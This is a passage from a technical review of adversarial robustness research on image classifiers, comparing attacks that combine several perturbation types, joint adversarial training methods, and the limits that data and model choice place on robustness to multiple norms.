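The adversarially trained networks resisted the known attacks better, but Croce and Hein could not certify any images for them. With MMR-Universal, they could certify 35.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. They used existing verification methods, one norm at a time, so these figures measure the effect of the training rather than the strength of the hull formula. The CIFAR-10 perturbation limits were also small (2 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 2/255 in L∞), between a sixth and a quarter of the usual ones.

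### Mixing two perturbations within one budget

Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who mixes two kinds of perturbation on one input. For two perturbation sets S₁ and S₂, an affine attack uses a change of the form

r = r₁ + r₂, with r₁ in βS₁ and r₂ in (1 − β)S₂,

where the attacker can choose any β between 0 and 1 for each input, and βS₁ means S₁ scaled down by β. With β = ½ and the limits of the earlier example, the attacker could add an L1 change of size 0.5 to an L∞ change of size 0.05.

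For a linear classifier and two norm balls, an attacker gains nothing by mixing perturbations from both. Any affine perturbation can be written as r = βs₁ + (1 − β)s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are full-size perturbations from the two balls. It changes the score by w·r = β(w·s₁) + (1 − β)(w·s₂), a weighted average of the separate effects of s₁ and s₂, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Since β = 0 and β = 1 give back the original attacks, the affine attack and the union have the same risk, whatever the data. This is the hull argument again, because the affine perturbations built from two norm balls are exactly the points of their convex hull. Tramèr and Boneh extend the proof to any model that is linear within the two balls around each example.

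Mixing perturbation types can defeat a nonlinear classifier that resists each type separately. Tramèr and Boneh's nonlinear classifier is robust to L∞ changes up to 1.5η or L1 changes up to 3. An affine attacker with β = ⅔ on the L∞ part can shift every weak feature by η, which moves its mean to zero, and still has an L1 budget of 1, enough to set x₀ to zero. The input then contains no information about the label. A linear classifier is no worse against the affine attack than against the union, so no linear classifier could have beaten guessing against the union at these limits.

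### Why rotations are different

The averaging argument depends on half the perturbation having half the effect. This may not hold for rotations. Turning an image by 15 degrees can have as much effect as turning it by 30, and the attacker can then use the remaining budget to add noise.

Tramèr and Boneh prove this for their model of spatial attacks, in which the attacker swaps x₀ with the feature at one of N positions. Scaling by β reduces the number of positions to βN. They take a linear classifier with all-positive weights, the largest on x₀, and construct an input for which the most damaging swap is with the nearest position. That swap needs only two positions (x₀'s own and its neighbour's), so the attacker can set β = 2/N and keep 1 − 2/N of the L∞ budget.

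Let L be the margin that a full L∞ attack removes. In the proof, the best swap also removes L, and the input starts with a margin of 1.1L. Either attack alone leaves 0.1L, so the input withstands the union. Together they leave

1.1L − L − (1 − 2/N)L = −(0.9 − 2/N)L,

which is −0.86L for N = 49. The theorem says that the affine attack has a strictly higher risk than the union whenever N is more than 2, but not how much higher, because the proof only has to produce inputs on which the mixture succeeds and both separate attacks fail.

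To measure the difference, Tramèr and Boneh tested networks they had trained on the more damaging of two attacks for each image. For L∞ changes with rotations, they drew random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, ran an L∞ attack with the remaining fraction of the budget on each result, and kept the most damaging image. For L∞ with L1, their attack updated the two perturbations in turn. The figures give the percentage of 1,000 test images that the networks classified correctly.

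| Data and perturbations | Worse of the two | Affine attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotations | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotations | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing L∞ noise with rotations lowered accuracy by 21.2 points on MNIST and 9.7 on CIFAR-10, while mixing L∞ and L1 noise lowered it by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh consider these results consistent with the theory and treat the L∞ and L1 mixture as no stronger than the union. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise would not have lowered the accuracy of an exactly linear model, so the 3.1-point drop may reflect some curvature near the data, or the combined search may have found perturbations that the separate attacks missed. They did not test the L∞ and L1 mixture on MNIST because gradient masking would have made the results unreliable.

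### Applying both perturbations in full

An affine attacker who rotates an image more can add less noise. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, consider this restriction unreasonable because faint noise doesn't change how a rotated image looks to a person. They let the attacker use the full budget for rotation and shift, then the full L∞ budget.

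For L1 and L∞ changes to a linear classifier, the cost of using both budgets in full is easy to state. The losses add, giving ε₁‖w‖∞ + ε∞‖w‖₁, which is at most twice the loss to the union. The weights spread over ten inputs would lose 0.632 instead of 0.316, and a margin of 0.5 would no longer be enough. The penalty that Demontis and colleagues tried on their spam and malware filters, which they call octagonal, has this form:

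(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞.

They introduced it to balance sparse weights against robust ones, but it also exactly equals the margin lost to an attacker who can add both an L∞ change of size 1 − ρ and an L1 change of size ρ to the same input.

Rowe and colleagues prove a limit on linear classifiers for the strong-and-weak-feature data when an attacker applies a rotation and then adds noise. The attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions and then change every feature by up to 2η. If N = d/8 and η ≥ 1/√d, where d is now the total number of features, no linear classifier is right more than half the time.

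Their proof works out what the best linear classifier would look like, but a shorter argument gives the same limit. Let m be the smallest absolute weight on any of the N positions. The attacker moves x₀ there and then shifts every feature against the label. Even if x₀ was right, it now adds at most m(1 − 2η) to the margin. Each of the other N − 1 positions holds a weak feature whose mean points the wrong way, and lowers the average margin by at least mη. The average margin is therefore at most

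m( 1 − (N + 1)η ).

Once (N + 1)η reaches 1, this is zero or less, and the classifier does no better than guessing. With η = 0.04, that happens at N = 24 positions, about half of the 49 possible with shifts of up to three pixels.

Rowe and colleagues state the theorem for d ≥ 24, but the last step of their proof contains a sign error. When η = 1/√d, the corrected condition holds for d ≥ 47. At d = 24, if x₀ is always right, a classifier that sums the three features that x₀ can reach is still right about 55% of the time.

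The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and Rowe and colleagues note that deep networks may do better. It also adds less to earlier results than it might seem, because when x₀ is normally distributed and N is large, Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on spatial attacks already implies that every classifier's average risk is close to one half at the same L∞ limit, even if the attacker can't combine perturbations.

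The experiments show a much larger difference between separate and combined attacks. Rowe and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, using different attacks during training, and tested each network on 300 combinations of rotation and shift. For the combined attack, they took the most damaging combination and ran a strong L∞ attack on the result. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, with an L∞ limit of 0.031, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

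| Trained against | L∞ | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Worse of the two | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both in sequence | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| A random choice of L∞, rotation or both | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The network trained on the union has 49.9% accuracy against the union but only 14.3% against the sequence. On MNIST, the accuracy of the same kind of network falls from 91.3% to 44.5%. These losses are much larger than those Tramèr and Boneh measured with affine attacks. Larger losses are expected when the attacker no longer has to divide a budget, but the training and the L∞ limit on CIFAR-10 also differ. The true accuracies against the sequence could be even lower, because the rotation that does the most damage alone may not be the most damaging one when combined with noise.

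Part of the loss in accuracy comes from how the network is trained. A network trained only on the combined attack reached 19.4% accuracy against it, while one with the same architecture reached 35.3% when trained on a random mixture of attacks. So 19.4% can't be a limit set by the data or by the size of the network.

With more kinds of change, the order in which the attacker applies them also matters. Two added perturbations give the same image in either order, but adding noise before a rotation gives a different image from adding it afterwards. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) combines L∞ noise with changes such as hue, saturation and rotation. It shows an L∞-trained model that recognises a warplane under one order of attacks but misclassifies it when the noise comes after the other changes.

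*CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for such combinations, compares two ResNet-50 networks. The one trained against L∞ attacks had 28.9% accuracy under L∞ attack and 3.1% when the attacker could combine L∞ noise with the other changes. The one trained on combined changes had 20.9% and 11.7% on the same two tests.

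## What training against several perturbations costs in practice

For a linear classifier, the dual norms give the exact worst-case loss over a union of norm balls. For a neural network, an attack algorithm has to search for the perturbation that causes the worst loss during training, and with several perturbation sets it has to search all of them. The training methods differ mainly in how they organise this search, how long it takes and how often it misses the worst perturbation.

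### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of a given size, then replaces the result with the nearest point in the allowed set. The direction depends on the norm used to measure the step. An L∞ step changes every input coordinate by the same amount, an L2 step changes each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, and an L1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient.

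An L1 attack that changes one number per step is too slow for training, since 20 steps change at most 20 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr and Boneh wrote an attack that changes many numbers per step, choosing those with the largest gradients and moving each by the same amount. When they fixed the fraction of numbers changed, the network overfitted to that version of the attack, so they drew the fraction at random between 0.5% and 20%.

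Two strategies for training against several perturbations are "max" and "avg". The max strategy runs every attack on each image and trains only on the version with the highest loss, which targets union risk. The avg strategy trains on all the versions and targets average risk. If the L∞ version of an image has a loss of 1.2 and the L1 version a loss of 1.1, the max strategy discards the L1 version even though its loss is almost as high. Both strategies need one more attack per image for every added perturbation set.

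### The shortfall in 2019

On CIFAR-10, the max strategy reached 61.1% union accuracy against L∞ and L1 changes, and the avg strategy reached 59.4%. The ceiling was 66.2%. On MNIST, with L∞ changes and rotations, the max strategy reached 83.8%, and the ceiling was 91.4%.

The ceiling's assumption of complete overlap explains little of the CIFAR-10 shortfall. The jointly trained network had 62.5% accuracy under the L1 attack, so it classified only 1.4% of the images correctly under the L1 attack but incorrectly under the L∞ attack. The other 3.7 points of the shortfall arise because its L1 accuracy was lower than the specialist's.

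Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels along its edges. A classifier could check for these pixels, pass images that have them to the rotation specialist and pass all others to the L∞ specialist. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would match the specialists' average accuracy, which works out at about 76.8%. Their avg-trained network reached 73.0%, so the loss in accuracy was not inherent in the data. However, the method relies on how the software fills in the edges, and it is not guaranteed to give the best union accuracy.

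Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks.

### How gradient masking defeated training on MNIST

Training against all three norms on MNIST went much worse. With perturbation limits of 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, models trained against a single norm had accuracies of 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% under their own attacks, so the upper limit for joint training is 71.8%. The max strategy reached 52.4% and the avg strategy 49.9%.

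Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the failure to the first layer of the L∞-trained network. Almost all of its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight and acted as thresholds, computing

ReLU(a(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(a(x − 0.7))

for a pixel value x and a positive constant a. Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1. An L∞ attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so it cannot switch these units on or off. This is a good defence against L∞ attacks.

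An L2 attack of size 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, which switches the units on. But an attack that follows gradients can't find which four to change. At a black pixel, the threshold unit outputs zero and still does after a slight increase, so its gradient is zero and the loss is flat where the attack starts. Attacks that use only the network's answers, not its gradients, can still find changes large enough to switch the units on.

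| MNIST network trained against | L2, PGD | L2, gradient-free attack | L2, all attacks | Union of three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, avg strategy | 77.7 | 64.6 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, max strategy | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The first two rows show why better optimisation would not have helped. Under the L2 attack used in training, the L∞ network has higher accuracy and lower loss than the L2 specialist, but its true L2 accuracy is 60 points lower. The L2 specialist is robust only because its training stopped at a solution with a higher loss. When training includes L∞ attacks, they push the network towards thresholds, and the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks then miss perturbations that still fool it. The 50% figure therefore reflects a faulty training signal and is weak evidence of what an MNIST classifier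 could achieve.

### Choosing the norm at every attack step

In the max strategy, each attack searches its own ball from start to finish, and the comparison comes only at the end. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, moved the comparison inside the attack. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), does the following at each step:

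1. compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation;
2. take an L∞ step, an L2 step and an L1 step from that same point;
3. project each result onto the ball for its own norm;
4. keep the one with the highest loss and continue from there.

A perturbation can therefore begin with L∞ steps and finish inside the L1 ball. All three candidates share one gradient computation, so a step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary attack step, compared with three times as much for separate attacks.

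On MNIST, with the same three limits as Tramèr and Boneh, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy under a mixture of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, compared with 42.1% for the max strategy and 34.9% for the avg strategy. The ceiling was 69.2%, so changing the max strategy's search reduced the shortfall from 27.1 points to 10.8. Maini and colleagues found that networks with more threshold filters were more vulnerable to gradient-free attacks, and the MSD network had fewer of these filters.

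The older strategies were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the settings Maini and colleagues tried for the max strategy gave more than 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD runs gave more than 50%. Nearly all the networks stayed above 50% against gradient-based attacks alone, so an evaluation without a gradient-free attack would have missed most of the difference.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with MSD had 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the avg strategy and 34.9% for the max strategy. The perturbation limits were 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. On MNIST, by contrast, the max strategy had done better than the avg strategy.

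The specialist networks in this experiment, each trained against one type of perturbation, do not give a usable upper bound on the accuracy of joint training. The L1 specialist withstood the L1 version of PGD reasonably well but kept only 7.9% accuracy under the full set of L1 attacks, while the jointly trained MSD network kept 53.0%. MSD also did slightly better than the L2 specialist under L2 attack (64.3% versus 61.6%) and slightly worse than the L∞ specialist under L∞ attack (48.0% versus 50.7%). Each specialist's accuracy comes from one training run, and a bad run makes a jointly trained network look better by comparison.

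### Cheaper training

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) saves time by drawing one of the three norms at random for each batch of images. Croce and Hein based extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) on the convex hull argument, so it leaves out L2 and alternates between L1 and L∞ attacks, adapting the choice as training proceeds.

They also avoided training from scratch by fine-tuning an L∞-trained ResNet-18 for three passes with each of five methods. The network started with 48.1% accuracy under L∞ attack and 7.7% under L1 attack. Depending on the method, fine-tuning lowered its L∞ accuracy by three to five points, to between 43.3% and 45.2%, and raised its L1 accuracy by about 40 points, to between 46.1% and 48.7%. With E-AT, the three passes took eight minutes.

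According to the hull argument, E-AT should work poorly when the L2 limit is large. At the usual L1 and L∞ limits, the hull contains L2 changes only up to 0.61. When other researchers raised the L2 limit to 1.5, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT had 25.5% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 35.7% for the max strategy. But the hull does not explain every result. With an L∞ limit of 2/255, it contains L2 changes only up to 0.31, yet E-AT had 64.1% accuracy under L2 attack at a limit of 0.5, about the same as the max strategy's 63.6%.

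Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, kept ordinary L∞ training and added random noise to the network's input. Every ten passes through the data, their method measures how strongly L2 attacks change each input on average, then gives more noise to the inputs that change most while holding the total noise constant. The network's final prediction averages over draws of the noise. The method adds about 10% to training time. It raised the union accuracy of four L∞-trained networks, which started at roughly 15% to 20%, by 14 to 20 points.

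That leaves it below MSD's 47%, but MSD used 50 attack steps per image. Patil and colleagues say that earlier joint methods take six to ten times as long in total as training against one attack. They also report that MSD loses its advantage over ordinary L∞ training when it uses only five steps.

They also offer a reason why L∞ training is a good starting point. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the worst L1 and L∞ perturbations spread over nearly all of the roughly 3,000 directions. In an L∞-trained ResNet-18, the perturbations for all three norms lay mostly within the same 250 directions. They attribute this to flatter decision boundaries.

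### Pairing outputs across attacks

In 2024, Jiang and Singh, in *RAMP*, started from the observation that fine-tuning an L∞-trained network on L1 attacks destroys much of its L∞ robustness within a single pass through the data. Their method tries to protect what the network can already do. For each batch of images, it

1. makes an L∞ version and an L1 version of every image;
2. finds the images whose L∞ version the network still classifies correctly;
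3. on those images, penalises the difference between the network's two sets of class probabilities, pushing the L1 output towards the L∞ output;
4. adds this penalty, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss of the max strategy for the two attacks.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the network's output probabilities for the L∞ version and q is those for the L1 version. With two classes, if the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on the L∞ version and 0.4 on the L1 version, the penalty is 0.33. It is zero when the outputs agree.

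The other part of RAMP mixes in ordinary training to recover accuracy on unaltered images. In each pass through the data, one copy of the network trains on clean images and another trains on attacked ones. Let gₙ and gₐ be the resulting changes to the weights of one layer, and c the cosine of the angle between them. The layer's weights then change by

β·c·gₙ + (1 − β)·gₐ,

with β = 0.5. If c is negative, the two kinds of training pull the layer in conflicting directions and the first term becomes zero. Jiang and Singh call this gradient projection, although the first term scales the clean update by the cosine alone and ignores the length of the adversarial one. The clean training adds 6 seconds to a pass that otherwise takes 78.

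The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, with perturbations limited to 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. The times come from Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Attacks in training | Seconds per pass | Union, fine-tuned | Union, from scratch | Clean, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | One random norm | 161 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 83.9 |
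| Avg | All three | 479 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 84.6 |
| Max | Worst of three | 466 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 80.4 |
| MSD | Worst norm at each step | 306 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 81.1 |
| E-AT | L1 or L∞ | 160 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 82.2 |
| RAMP | L1 and L∞, paired | Between E-AT and max | 42.9 | 44.6 | 81.2 |

Jiang and Singh tested RAMP with AutoAttack and copied the other from-scratch results from Croce and Hein, who used two of AutoAttack's four components. Croce and Hein had earlier found these two accurate enough for adversarially trained networks, so the difference in attacks probably matters little.

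RAMP's lead over the max strategy is small, about the size of the standard deviations over five runs (0.6 and 0.7 points). The 44.6% also comes from setting λ to 5. With λ = 2, the value Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments, RAMP has the same 44.0% as the max strategy and 82.1% accuracy on clean images. Its clearest advantages over the max strategy are therefore clean accuracy and training time.

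RAMP's lead over E-AT is larger on bigger networks. Jiang and Singh used RAMP to fine-tune a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 originally trained with extra data, and reached 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10. E-AT reached 51.6% from the same starting network. On ImageNet, with limits of 255 in L1, 2 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞, RAMP reached 29.1% with a small transformer and E-AT reached 23.4%. Patil and colleagues reported 32% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but they used smaller limits in L1 (72) and L∞ (2/255), so the results are not comparable.

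### Where the 2026 figures come from

*Auto-ART* reported a 23.5-point drop in 2026 for L∞-trained networks, so the figure does not measure the effect of joint training. Its "worst case" is the lowest of the separate accuracies for each norm, which can be higher than union accuracy.

The paper defines the 23.5-point figure in three different ways. In the abstract, it is the gap between average and worst-case robustness. In the results, it is the mean drop from L∞ accuracy to the worst case, and the gap between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points. In two figure captions, it is the drop for a single leading model. The configuration also lists four L1 limits from 1 to 10 without specifying which one produced the result, and L1 accuracy would differ greatly between them.

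The evaluation also uses only one L1 attack, but this is a smaller concern because that attack alone came within 1.2 points of the combined L1 attacks on Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network. Experiments with stated limits found larger drops. At an L1 limit of 12, Croce and Hein's L∞-trained ResNet-18 fell from 48.1% to a union accuracy of 7.7%, and Maini and colleagues' fell from 50.7% to 15.6%. The direction of the *Auto-ART* result is therefore credible, but its size is not reliable.

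*Auto-ART* also describes two broader studies by Dai and colleagues. MultiRobustBench, from 2023, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each and found worst-case performance below random guessing. This result depends heavily on the strength of the strongest attacks. A 2025 study trained networks on attacks introduced one after another and penalized changes in the networks' outputs, which helped them retain more robustness to the earlier attacks.

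### Better joint training and better specialists

A jointly trained network's union accuracy is a lower bound on the best achievable union accuracy, provided that stronger attacks don't reduce it. The theorems on conflicting perturbations would predict the shortfalls if real images resembled the strong-and-weak-feature data, but weak attacks, poor settings and short training also produce shortfalls.

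Some of the improvement since 2019 came from training. The max strategy scored 34.9% on CIFAR-10 in Maini and colleagues' experiments and 44.0% in Croce and Hein's, with the same type of network and nearly the same limits. This nine-point difference between two implementations of one algorithm is larger than any difference between algorithms in the table.

The size of the remaining gap depends on which specialist is the baseline. In the from-scratch comparison, the L∞ attack is the limiting one, because joint networks reach 54.0% under L1 attack and 68.4% under L2 attack. An ordinary L∞ specialist reaches 47.4% accuracy, 7.3 points above the avg strategy, 3.4 above the max strategy and 2.8 above RAMP. But gradient projection also helps specialists. Jiang and Singh used it to train an L∞ specialist with 48.3% accuracy, 3.7 points above RAMP. Better methods have narrowed the gap left by the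 avg strategy but have not clearly improved on a well-tuned max strategy.

The largest network, a WideResNet-70-16, lost 11 points of L∞ accuracy, compared with three to five for the ResNet-18. *Auto-ART* lists its leaderboard accuracy under L∞ attack as 65.87%, and after fine-tuning with RAMP it was 54.7%. The original training was long and used extra data, whereas the fine-tuning was brief. Croce and Hein had turned to fine-tuning to avoid the heavy computation of training such a network from scratch against several norms, so the loss may be due as much to the short fine-tuning as to any conflict between the attacks.

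## Whether the conflict lies in the data, the sample or the model

A jointly trained network can perform worse than the specialists for three reasons. First, there may be no classifier that withstands both attacks. Second, one may exist, but the training set may be too small to distinguish it from others that fit the same examples. Third, the model may be unable to represent it, or the training method may fail to find it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, group explanations of the loss in ordinary accuracy in a similar way.

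### Classes that come too close

For a finite set of labelled examples, there is an exact test of whether any classifier can withstand two perturbation sets S and T. The only obstacle is an input that would need two different labels. Such an input exists when an attacker can turn an example x of one class and an example x′ of another into the same thing, so that x + r = x′ + r′. The difference x′ − x is then r − r′. If both sets are symmetric, meaning that they contain −r whenever they contain r, this is a sum of two allowed changes. A classifier that makes no errors under either attack therefore exists exactly when no difference between examples of different classes lies in

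S + S, T + T or S + T,

where S + T contains every sum of one change from S and one from T. The classifier simply gives each example's label to every input that an attacker can reach from it.

For L1 changes up to ε₁ and L∞ changes up to ε∞, every such difference z must pass three tests:

- max |zᵢ| > 2ε∞;
- Σ |zᵢ| > 2ε₁;
- Σ max(|zᵢ| − ε∞, 0) > ε₁.

In the last test, an L∞ attack on one example closes up to ε∞ of the gap between the two examples in each input coordinate, and an L1 attack on the other example has to close the rest.

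Passing the two single-norm tests does not guarantee that one classifier can withstand both attacks. Let ε∞ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 1, and suppose two examples of different classes have 100 coordinates and differ by (1.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). The largest entry is 1.1, which is above 2ε∞ = 0.2, so one classifier can withstand the L∞ attack on both examples. The entries add up to 11, which is above 2ε₁ = 2, so another can withstand the L1 attack. But the difference is also the sum of (1, 0, …, 0), which is within the L1 limit, and (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which is within the L∞ limit. An L1 attack on one example and an L∞ attack on the other can therefore produce the same point, so no classifier can withstand both attacks on both examples.

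The mixed test matters when a few inputs differ a lot and many differ a little. It adds nothing for purely black and white images. If k pixels differ, the single-norm tests require k > 2ε₁ and ε∞ < ½, which together imply the mixed test, k(1 − ε∞) > ε₁.

### What distances between real images show

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class withstands every change up to r. For changes of 8/255, 2r is only 0.063. The paper reports that the smallest L∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 0.212 for two training images and 0.220 for a test image and a training image.

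These distances are enough to decide only the L∞ test. An L∞ distance of 0.212 means that at least one colour value differs by that much, and two images with no other difference would fail both the L1 test and the mixed test at an L1 limit of 12. But such images would look almost identical. Two CIFAR-10 images fail the mixed test at the usual limits only if they differ by at most 3,072 × 8/255 + 12, or about 108 in total, which is an average of 9/255 per colour value. They fail the L1 test only if they differ by at most 2/255 on average. Photographs of different classes are probably almost never that similar, but confirming this guess would require measuring L1 distances.

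An impossibility theorem could still hold even if the images passed all three tests. In the strong-and-weak-feature data with 10,000 weak features, independent noise makes two examples differ by about 1.1 in a typical weak feature. Their L1 distance is around 11,000 and their L∞ distance is usually above 5. Any sample of realistic size therefore easily passes the tests at the theorem's limits of 2 for L1 and 0.08 for L∞. Yet on new examples, no classifier chosen without seeing them has an average risk below one half. A classifier can withstand both attacks on the sample only by memorising the noise in each example.

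The same objection weakens the reply to Tsipras and colleagues in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, since samples of the artificial data contain no close pairs from different classes either. The paper acknowledges that its measurements don't prove robustness on the underlying distribution. It also describes a network that reached 99.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under L∞ attack after training on those same images. This result shows that a network can represent a robust classifier for a known sample, which is weaker than showing that one rule works on new images.

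Raghunathan and colleagues offer a better argument, that imperceptible changes preserve the true label. If so, a classifier robust to both perturbation sets must exist, as explained earlier.

### Losses that infinite data would not remove

The data can also force a partial loss. Suppose examples of class y come from N(yμ, I), where μ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2) has 100 entries equal to 0.2. The attacker can change each example by up to 0.2 in L∞ norm or up to 2 in L1 norm. The figures are percentages of examples classified correctly.

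| Weights | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| First input only | 96.4 | 50.0 |
| Equal on all inputs | 57.1 | 97.7 |
| 1 on the first input, 0.09 on the others | 91.0 | 91.0 |

The specialists in the top two rows are the best possible classifiers, linear or not, against their own attacks. A single classifier facing both attacks is more limited, because an attacker can bring the class means closer together by applying the L1 change (2, 0, …, 0) to one class and an L∞ change of 0.2 to the other. The means then differ by (1.8, 0.2, …, 0.2), a distance of 2.69. The best possible accuracy in distinguishing two such Gaussians is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below half that distance, or 91.1%. Swapping the attacks between the classes and averaging gives the same limit on average accuracy. The specialists average 97.0%, so about six points of the gap are inherent in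 the data, although the two perturbation sets are far from mutually exclusive.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) finds a lasting tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and L2 robustness in models that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. For Gaussian classes with mean yμ and covariance Σ, the most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, and the most robust one has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the size of the attack. In the earlier example with means y and 0.2y and variances 1 and 0.01, the accurate classifier scores 98.7% on clean data and 67.2% under an L2 attack of size 0.2. The robust classifier scores 91.8% on clean data and 82.5% under the same attack. Both classifiers assume that the learner knows the distribution exactly.

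### Too few examples to find the classifier

Robustness can require much more data than accuracy even when a robust classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for examples drawn from N(yθ, σ²I), where the unknown vector θ has length √d. If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on unperturbed inputs. But every learning algorithm needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand L∞ changes of a fixed size.

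In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker subtracts the learner's best estimate of the class mean from each new example. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than the L∞ limit, the attack is allowed and cancels everything the learner has learned about the classes. More examples bring the estimate closer to the true mean θ, until its entries are too large to cancel.

The dual norm explains the upper bound. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. A learner who multiplies each of n examples by its label and averages the results gets θ plus noise with standard deviation 5/√n. The average margin is about 10,000 for any n, but the noise increases the norms of the weights.

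| Weights | L1 norm | L∞ norm | Accuracy under an L∞ attack of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 40,700 | About 20 | About half |
| Average of 25 examples | 11,700 | About 5 | Above 99.9% |
| θ itself | 10,000 | 1 | Above 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues consider only L∞ attacks, but additional examples also lower the L∞ norm of the weights, which helps against L1 attacks. In this model, a shortage of data weakens the classifier against both attacks without creating a conflict between them.

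However, a small sample can make robust training reduce ordinary accuracy. In an example based on Raghunathan and colleagues' analysis of regression, the true coefficients of the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and the only training example gives no information about them. The smallest-norm fit sets both to 0. Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value of 1 changes both to ½. This halves the error in the first coefficient but gives the second an error of ½. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and the second's mean square is more than three times the first's, predictions get worse overall. Once the training points span every direction, the fit is exact and the tradeoff disappears.

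Their CIFAR-10 experiments support the same conclusion. L∞ training reduced accuracy on clean images less as the training set grew. They then used a standard network to label 500,000 unlabelled images and added these to the training set. Accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% on clean images and from 45.8% to 58.5% under L∞ attack. A standard network scored 95.2% on clean images, so a smaller tradeoff remained. For rotations and shifts, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean images even without the extra data (95.0%, against 94.6% for standard training).

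These experiments compare accuracy with robustness to one perturbation set. The corresponding test for two norms would measure whether the gap between a network trained against both and networks trained against each alone also narrows with more data.

Networks can fit the training set under attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% accuracy on training images under L∞ attack but 43.5% on test images. More data is one remedy, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is another. It raised the test accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3%.

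### Models that cannot represent the classifier

Linear classifiers can fail on data that a nonlinear classifier handles easily. With limits of 0.1 in L∞ and 1 in L1, suppose two examples of different classes, again with 100 inputs, lie at (0.3, 0.07, …, 0.07) and its negative. Their difference passes all three tests, so some classifier withstands both attacks. No linear classifier does, because it would also have to withstand every change in the convex hull of the two sets of allowed changes. The hull contains (0.3, 0.07, …, 0.07), which combines an L1 change of 0.23 with an L∞ change of 0.07, so changes in the hull can move both examples to zero. For the same reason, no classifier, linear or not, withstands the affine attack on these examples.

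Schmidt and colleagues give a statistical example in which each of an example's d coordinates is +1 or −1 and matches a class pattern with probability ½ + τ. Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1. A linear classifier with weights of +1 or −1 in the right pattern has an average margin of 2,000, and an L∞ attack of size 0.2 removes all of it. A classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign is unaffected by any L∞ change below 1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this kind of classifier can learn from a single example when τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), while linear classifiers need many more.

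Taking signs makes L1 attacks up to twice as effective, because a change of just over 1 now moves the score by 2. The average margin is 2,000, so this matters only when the L1 limit approaches 1,000. The nonlinear classifier therefore withstands both attacks at moderate sizes. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for L∞ robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

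### Training that moves away from the classifier

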